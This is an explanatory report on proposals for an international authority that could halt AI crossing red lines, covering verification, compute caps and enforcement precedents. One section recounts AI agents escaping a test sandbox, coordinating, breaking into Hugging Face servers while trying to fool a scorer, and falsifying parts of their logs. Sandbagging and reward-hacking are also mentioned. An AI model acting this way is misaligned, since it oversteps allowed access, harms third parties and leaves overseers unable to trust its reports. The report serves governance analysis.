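# Should an international body have the power to halt AI that crosses red lines?

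## What a power to halt AI means and who has asked for one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A company trains such a system by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. A large training run can occupy a data centre for months. Deployment means putting the trained system to use, either inside the company or by releasing it to others. Both steps take a certain amount of calculation, called compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

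A red line is an agreed limit on what an AI system may do or be able to do, or on how people may build or use it. One example would be a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval. A power to halt is the legal authority to order that a training run or a deployment stop. An inspector who can only enter a data centre and report breaches does not have this power, and neither does a panel of scientists that can only advise governments to act. No international body has this power over AI today. Many of the scientists, campaigners and company leaders who call for international oversight are asking for something weaker.

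### Six powers an international body could hold

Phrases like "an IAEA for AI" (after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and reports breaches) can refer to very different levels of authority. It helps to separate these levels, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the body could do | What a developer could still lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish evidence | Report on what frontier AI can do and how dangerous it is | Anything |
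| Set standards | Write tests and limits for states or companies to adopt | Anything, until a national law adopts the standard |
| Inspect | Examine models, records and data centres | Carry on, whatever the inspectors find |
| Certify | Declare that a model, a company or a country's rules meet the standard | Carry on without the certificate, and perhaps lose customers or whole markets |
| Order a stop | Direct that a training run or a deployment end | Appeal, if the rules allow it |
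| Enforce the stop | Impose penalties, or cut off chips, power or trade | Nothing that restores the project |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already has the weakest of these powers. In September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

Refusing to certify a company's AI can come close to a halt in practice, because a company that loses access to the large economies loses most of its income. It can still keep training, though, and keep using the model in-house. The order to stop can also come from a national regulator, while the international body only checks that regulators do their job. Most of the proposals below work roughly this way, though they are easily mistaken for demands that a world authority shut down data centres itself.

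### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

One of the strongest early proposals came from the leaders of OpenAI, an AI developer. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict the degree of deployment and the level of security.

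The power to restrict deployment is the most important because, at its strictest, it would let the organisation forbid deployment altogether. The proposal therefore goes beyond certification and includes at least half of a power to halt AI. The other half is authority to stop a training run, which the three leaders did not mention. The closest they came was a separate suggestion that developers might agree to cap how fast frontier capability grows each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement. They did not say how the organisation would deal with a laboratory that exceeded the cap.

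OpenAI also firmly opposed stopping the technology altogether. It argued that because superintelligence was getting cheaper to build every year and more groups were building it, preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. It said companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of the future agency's rules, which individual countries could then make law. OpenAI wanted models below a high threshold to be free of licences and audits. It also wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

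### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, started them in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The statements from these meetings matter here because people from both leading AI countries signed them, including the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and, at later meetings, a researcher from the American developer Anthropic.

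The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
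- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The enforcement plan relies on national governments. Each would register models and training runs above a threshold, which would let it see the most advanced AI inside its borders and give it some means to restrain dangerous models. National regulators would adopt matching rules. International auditors would then assess whether a country's rules met the global standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result.

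So the international auditor in this scheme examines a country's regulations and never has to give orders to a laboratory. On the scale above, IDAIS asked for certification with a heavy commercial penalty. That penalty would matter less to a state with a very large home market, or to one that builds frontier AI mainly for its armed forces. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions with "enforcement mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to include a power to halt, but they did not specify one.

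Six months later, in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) set out a more detailed plan for an international body. It would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that each country adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. Over time, the body could set standards and verify that states applied them. Before deploying a model above a set capability threshold, developers would have to give their own government a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design was safe.

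The IDAIS statement proposes a power to halt AI in a single sentence, which places that power with national governments. For models past an early-warning threshold, a state could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before further training or deployment. The more ambitious long-term goal was an international regime to "prevent the development" of models that could cause global catastrophe. The signatories accepted that their proposed body was only a beginning and that states would later have to go further.

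In Shanghai in July 2025, the group asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to IDAIS. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement, as he had the ones from Beijing and Venice. The group's tone had changed more than the institution it proposed. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, pointed out in its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) that earlier statements had put the main risks in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

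The latest statement is narrower. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a call for states to coordinate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, after a warning that people with very little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The priorities were to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and build the capacity to evaluate them. The scientists have grown more alarmed since Beijing, but their requests have not become stronger. They may have settled on what governments might accept soon.

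### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The broadest appeal for red lines came from civil society. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, and have them in operation "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN in September 2025, according to the French Center for AI Safety (2025), which runs the campaign with The Future Society, a governance think tank.

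The organisers gave examples of red lines but left scientists and diplomats to define the actual lines. Some examples concern human conduct, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system. Others concern the systems, such as models that copy themselves without authorisation, or models that nobody can shut down immediately if human control fails.

In their answers to common questions, the organisers described enforcement through an international treaty to harmonise the rules, national regulators to license advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA to develop audit methods and verify compliance independently. The international body would therefore set standards and inspect, while national governments would keep the power to grant or refuse licences. The organisers also pointed out that OpenAI's own safety framework commits it to halt further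 development of a model with critical cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

More than 200 people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at its launch. By mid-2026 it had more than 90 organisations and over 300 prominent signatories, including 15 Nobel or Turing laureates and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. The Chinese developer Z.ai joined as an organisation. These signatures show that people inside the companies are concerned about unacceptable risks, but they do not commit the companies to an international regulator.

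The AI news outlet Transformer covered the launch in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. It called the appeal a meaningful step towards international consensus but thought it unlikely to change concrete governance, largely because of American opposition.

That judgement has held up fairly well. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops within six months. Participants kept arriving at the same six areas of concern:

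- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is useful groundwork for a treaty, though people who attend workshops on red lines are a friendly sample.

The appeal asks for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' own plan for that date was only a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them. Some progress followed in September 2026, when the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to *consider* a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and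 convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

Convening states would alert governments to a danger, but they would still have to decide what to do about it. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, which in effect moves the target to late 2027.

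### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has called for three kinds of halt. In March 2023, its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. In October 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it.

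The third version dates from 24 September 2026. Aguirre, the institute's president, demanded that every country do the following immediately:

- license AI systems before development and again before release
- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives where the harm is significant
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement"
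- shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. It had become a common worry by then. AI Safety Connect, which organises events alongside UN meetings, issued a statement about it the same day.

The institute asked to halt something different each time, first models above a certain power, then superintelligence, and then a particular way of building AI. The proposed duration also changed, from six months to an open-ended ban. In each case, the institute addressed laboratories and national governments and did not ask for an international body with the authority to stop anyone. Requiring a licence before development would give each government a power to halt in the full sense, and market exclusion would extend some of that power across borders.

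Other campaigners want an international body to hold this power. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, has proposed a treaty that would create an agency modeled on the IAEA. Developers would need the agency's approval before large training runs and before deployment, so withholding it would amount to an order to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long worried about superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement.

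The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* covers a September 2026 call to pause frontier AI worldwide. A moratorium differs from a standing power to halt AI, and it is possible to support either without the other. Under a moratorium everyone stops, so nobody needs to judge whether a particular model has crossed a line, although somebody must catch violators and decide when work may resume. A standing power lets development continue, and the authority steps in when it finds a breach. This interferes with much less research but depends on someone noticing the breach in time.

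Support for keeping AI under human control has also spread beyond the AI safety community. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and the campaign group ControlAI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Their endorsement doesn't show that they all support a world regulator, since a declaration that humans should stay in charge is compatible with almost any point on the scale.

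### What the company leaders want now

In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no proposal for an institution. Their positions have since become more specific and have diverged.

In February 2025, Hassabis proposed a research collaboration on frontier AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with an institute like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects and a wider body in which many countries would have a say over how the technology is used. Monitoring falls in the same place on the scale as inspection. The collaboration would also slow AI development, because laboratories that share a project have less reason to race each other.

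On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They also said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2023 their main argument about stopping had been that it was risky and probably impossible. The new proposal is more restrictive than the old one, because the default at each limit is to wait. But it relies on competing laboratories' promises to hold back, whereas OpenAI had earlier proposed an international authority with its own right to inspect and restrict them.

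Amodei has moved furthest on domestic regulation. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought the risks were too poorly understood for detailed rules, and by 2025 it supported state laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough, and proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, under rules that guard against political favouritism.

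This is a national power to halt deployment. Internationally, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies that would adopt compatible safety standards, share a supply of chips and deny those chips to adversaries. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so no international body could overrule a member's decision to allow a model's deployment.

By the autumn he was writing about speed as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training. He had changed his mind because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's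 agents had attacked outside systems that summer. His plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit their rate of progress, and the last step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. However, he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased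 to believe that safe AI is possible.

These positions are in some tension, because enforcing a legal speed limit requires somebody with the authority to order a company to halt, even if only for a while. Amodei's disagreement with PauseAI is therefore partly about who gives the order and how long it lasts. In June, Amodei wrote that governments may need more aggressive measures than the ones he was proposing if the most powerful systems come to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and that this could happen relatively soon.

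## Drawing a red line and detecting a breach

Before anyone can order a halt, inspectors have to establish that a developer has crossed a line or is about to. How well they can do that depends on what the line restricts. Some limits that almost everyone supports are very hard to check, and the easiest one to check is only loosely related to danger.

### Four kinds of line

| What the line restricts | Example | What an inspector would measure | When a breach shows |
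|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Nobody may use AI to build a biological weapon | Records of requests and answers, and signs of a weapons project elsewhere | Often during or after the harm |
| Observed behaviour | No system may copy itself without permission | Logs of what the system did, in tests and in real work | Before the harm if a test provokes it, otherwise as it happens or later |
| Measured capability | No system may be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | After training, and before release if the tests are good |
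| Training compute | No training run may exceed a set number of FLOP | How many chips a developer has, how fast they run and for how long | Before the model is finished |

Limits on use attract little opposition in principle, since most states have already renounced biological weapons, whether or not AI helps to make them. But such a line may add little, because it binds whoever misuses a model and gives an authority no reason to stop the developer until somebody has tried to misuse it. Records of conversations are also a poor guide to intent. The American think tank IFP cites research in which current models design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but a vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask for that kind of help too.

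Limits on behaviour lead to disputes about what was permitted. Engineers routinely copy models between servers, and customers value agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) partly because they find unexpected routes to a goal. In a technical report on its own agents, OpenAI concedes that it sometimes wants hidden shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. Laboratories also provoke bad behaviour in sealed tests in order to fix it, so an authority that shut down every model that misbehaved in a test would punish the companies that test most thoroughly.

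A red line based on capability comes closest to what people fear. But MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), points out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test reveals a dangerous skill, the model exists and somebody could steal it. Tests can also miss a skill because the testers asked in the wrong way or because the model performed below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. So a low score is only weak evidence that the model hasn't crossed the line, even though a high score is strong evidence that it has.

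Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they settle for limiting compute because inspectors can count it in advance. The objection is that a large number of calculations is not dangerous in itself, so a cap can block a big medical model and let through a smaller, better-designed system that is far more dangerous. Their draft allows exemptions for harmless large models, but the failure to catch dangerous smaller ones is harder to fix.

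### The limit on recursive self-improvement

This proposal fits none of the four categories neatly, because it concerns how a company does its research. Its supporters also want different rules. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 would forbid self-improvement without human approval, the Future of Life Institute would halt the work, and Amodei would impose a speed limit. Under the Beijing wording, a laboratory could hand nearly all its research to AI if a person approved it.

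An inspector would need figures from inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes three candidates: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides up its compute. These figures can change gradually, without any single event that signals a breach, so somebody has to choose a threshold beforehand. IFP would have companies move staff and compute to other work once they passed such a threshold, but it leaves its value to later analysis.

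Whether this line belongs on the list is partly a factual dispute. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter based on the claim that full automation of AI research was close. According to IFP, Anthropic's recent models follow a steeper trend on the company's own benchmarks, while the research group Epoch AI had found no general speed-up by August. The case for a special limit is much weaker if automation only keeps progress on its present course. If automation sharply accelerates progress, the warning would still come before the harm, but perhaps only shortly before it.

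### How long a hidden cluster would need

The compute behind a training run follows from a simple formula:

Total compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × time

MIRI's draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires owners to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose somebody secretly trains a model on exactly 16 H100s, which they would not have to declare. Each chip can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second using 8-bit numbers, a fast, low-precision format. A well-run project might use half of that capacity.

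16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Scher and colleagues get the same answer. They chose the two thresholds so that anyone can own the undeclared hardware, but a forbidden run on it would be impractically slow.

A violator who hides more chips gets there much sooner. The times below use the same assumptions, and the last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think the cluster would be to find.

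| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Can inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes |

A thousand chips would have cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and every major government could afford. A large, known data centre could breach the cap in an afternoon (bottom row), so inspectors need to know what declared chips are being used for as well as where they are.

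A fixed cap also weakens over time. Better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after a treaty took effect, a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would match what 10²⁴ could do at the start, and the 16-chip cluster could finish it in 81 days. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. States could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually worry about home computers. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into algorithms.

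Developers also add a lot of capability after the main training run, in a stage called post-training. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. The draft caps post-training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, which the 16-chip cluster would reach in 73 days. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many were open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can copy, so a violator could build on one of them. Giving a model more time to reason before it answers can also make it more capable without further training, and a training cap does not cover that gain.

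### What the Oxford report found

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published in July 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked whether states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They deliberately made the problem hard for themselves, with four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
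- Algorithms improve quickly, so a given amount of compute buys much more capability.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

They found that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They also found that some activities, especially the detailed behaviour of AI-enabled weapons, may remain impossible to verify for both political and technical reasons. Governments can improve the prospects for verification now, they concluded, through research and policy, for example by keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment.

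The optimism depends heavily on that serious effort. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of work. They give only a "maybe" after the same five years to detecting and responding to AI emergencies, which matters a great deal to a body that may have to halt AI quickly.

Secrecy is the central difficulty, because a state must prove what its chips did without revealing its models or data. In the method Harack and colleagues think most workable, hardware first produces a cryptographic commitment for the code and data in use, a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anybody changed them. The state later submits the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Software there confirms that the originals match the commitments, tests whether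 the work followed the rules, and releases only the result. The commitments could come from security features already in some leading AI chips or from new devices attached to the network.

### Four ways to look for a breach

Chip tracking follows AI chips from the factory to the data centre. It looks feasible because production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest features. China's growing chip industry complicates tracking. Tracking also misses chips sold before it began, and it cannot show what anyone does with a chip. The United States already restricts chip exports, but in its 2026 report IFP still urged it to close gaps in those controls and develop ways to monitor compute abroad.

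Data-centre inspection could start sooner than most other methods because it relies mainly on people, cameras and meters. The IAEA already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Inspectors could count chips, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. They would struggle to tell from the outside whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, and they could visit only the sites they know about. Harack and colleagues think human inspectors are too unreliable, and too much of a security risk, to support an agreement on their own. The tools are mostly ready, but no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to use them in AI data centres.

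Hardware-based checks could provide much more detail. Existing security features on chips could help now, but new ones would take years to reach most of the world's chips. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms that can withstand a capable state could realistically be developed in two to five years. Rivals would also have to trust these mechanisms, but nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Devices placed elsewhere in the data centre might need only months of focused work, but nobody knows how expensive or difficult they would be to use at scale, and they provide no information about chips outside the scheme. A year after the Oxford report, IFP was still recommending that the US government and industry set up a consortium, build hardware testbeds and construct a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that serious work had barely begun.

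Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They could examine training methods and unreleased models, which satellites and power meters cannot reveal. However, they can miss whatever the company keeps from them, and they know nothing about companies that refuse to admit them. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026 and plans to bring in several organisations. This is probably the quickest of the four to introduce, but it depends on the company's consent until a law requires it.

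### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were trying to fool the automated scorer. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

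A ban on harmful uses would not have covered this incident, because no person set out to attack Hugging Face. The incident would have crossed a line on behaviour, since the agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. It is debatable whether it crossed a capability line, because the Beijing scientists' limit on autonomous cyberattacks applies only to those that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and Amodei considers the economic damage minimal. A compute cap as low as MIRI's would almost certainly have prevented the incident, but only by preventing nearly all frontier AI of the past year or two. A higher cap might have allowed the model and would have given no warning of the escape.

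Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. But OpenAI reports that an internal team had already observed agents reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

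An international inspector who counted chips would have seen an ordinary workload in an ordinary data centre. Rules about released products might have missed it too. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover a model used only inside a company. Tests of the product that customers use would also have been an unreliable guide, because OpenAI found in later experiments that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings.

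An embedded evaluator would have had the best chance of noticing. But OpenAI's staff saw the early signs and let the work continue, so an evaluator would have needed a duty to report such signs to someone outside the company. Even then, people might have disagreed about what the signs meant. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the episode mainly as a security problem, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies.

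The investigation afterwards also shows that outside access is still limited. METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They praised OpenAI's openness and said they had disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, which is a problem for any inspector who relies on a model's own logs.

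### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as another measure of capability. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, the tester records the probability the model gave it based only on the text before it. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of two.

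Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from improvements in this kind of prediction, so the measure should work no matter how much of the research AI does. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors.

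Perplexity would appeal to an inspector because it is a single number that developers already track, but it is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Scoring per character would remove that distortion, but every company would still need to use the same text and keep it out of its training data.

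Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its main training run. But he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system for pacing AI would need to address. He stresses that loss describes only the raw model and leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore add a good deal of capability at that stage without changing the model's loss score.

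The July incident shows why that gap matters. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had sometimes rewarded its agents for cheating, and that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the attack. A perplexity score measured before reinforcement learning would not have revealed the cheating.

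## Ordering a stop and enforcing it

Once inspectors have found a breach, somebody has to decide how to respond and enforce the decision. The IAEA is the usual model for an AI authority, but it has no power to shut down a facility itself.

Under the IAEA statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board must tell the state to correct the breach and must report it to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. If the state fails to act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment it provided. The agency can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These penalties have little effect on a country that builds its own centrifuges and doesn't rely on the agency for equipment.

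Only the UN Security Council can authorise force or require all states to impose sanctions. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision.

### Fifteen months in the Iran case

Iran shows how long this process can take even when nobody uses a veto.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in breach of its inspection agreement |
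| 4 February 2006 | The Board asks the Director General to report Iran to the Security Council |
| 29 March 2006 | The Council's president issues a statement |
| 31 July 2006 | The Council demands that Iran suspend uranium enrichment |
| 23 December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions |

Counting from the Board's finding understates the agency's delay, because the finding came more than two years after the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had reported secret nuclear activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board approved IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and left the timing of a report to the Security Council for later. Some of the delay was deliberate. UN News' *UN body finds Iran's nuclear treaty breaches within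 Security Council competence* (2005) records that ElBaradei welcomed it because it gave diplomacy more time.

The sanctions blocked trade in sensitive nuclear and missile equipment and froze the assets of people and organisations involved in the programmes. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) reports that Russia's representative stressed that the measures did not permit the use of force. Iran's representative called the demand to suspend enrichment unlawful, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

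In the agency's most recent attempt, the Board again found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026) but did not refer it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. That took almost exactly as long as the entire process leading to sanctions in 2005 and 2006. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

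AI could change a great deal in fifteen months. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

15 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 2^4.2 ≈ 18

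At that rate, a developer who kept working between the finding and the sanctions would end up with models that handle tasks about 18 times as long. The best public models now handle tasks of about 27 hours, so that would mean roughly 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. The trend may not hold that long, and a longer time horizon doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. But an AI authority could not rely on a process this slow, and would need the power to order a temporary stop before hearing the arguments.

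### Uranium, chips and models

The nuclear analogy works best for chips. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can produce. Training frontier AI models has a similar bottleneck in advanced chips. Both chips and uranium have peaceful uses, so inspectors have to check what their owners do with them.

Nuclear inspectors can use physics to get a fairly clear idea of how close a country is to a bomb. Before the war of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A weapon needs about 90 per cent, and the 2015 nuclear deal had allowed 3.67 per cent. Nobody can tell as clearly from a FLOP count how close a developer is to a dangerous AI.

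The analogy is much weaker for trained models, because a model is a file. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and no inspector can prove that every copy is accounted for. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, argues in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He points to the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could police every use of AI, but they apply less to inspecting the data centres that train new frontier models. The Oxford researchers thought such inspections would be feasible after several years of serious work.

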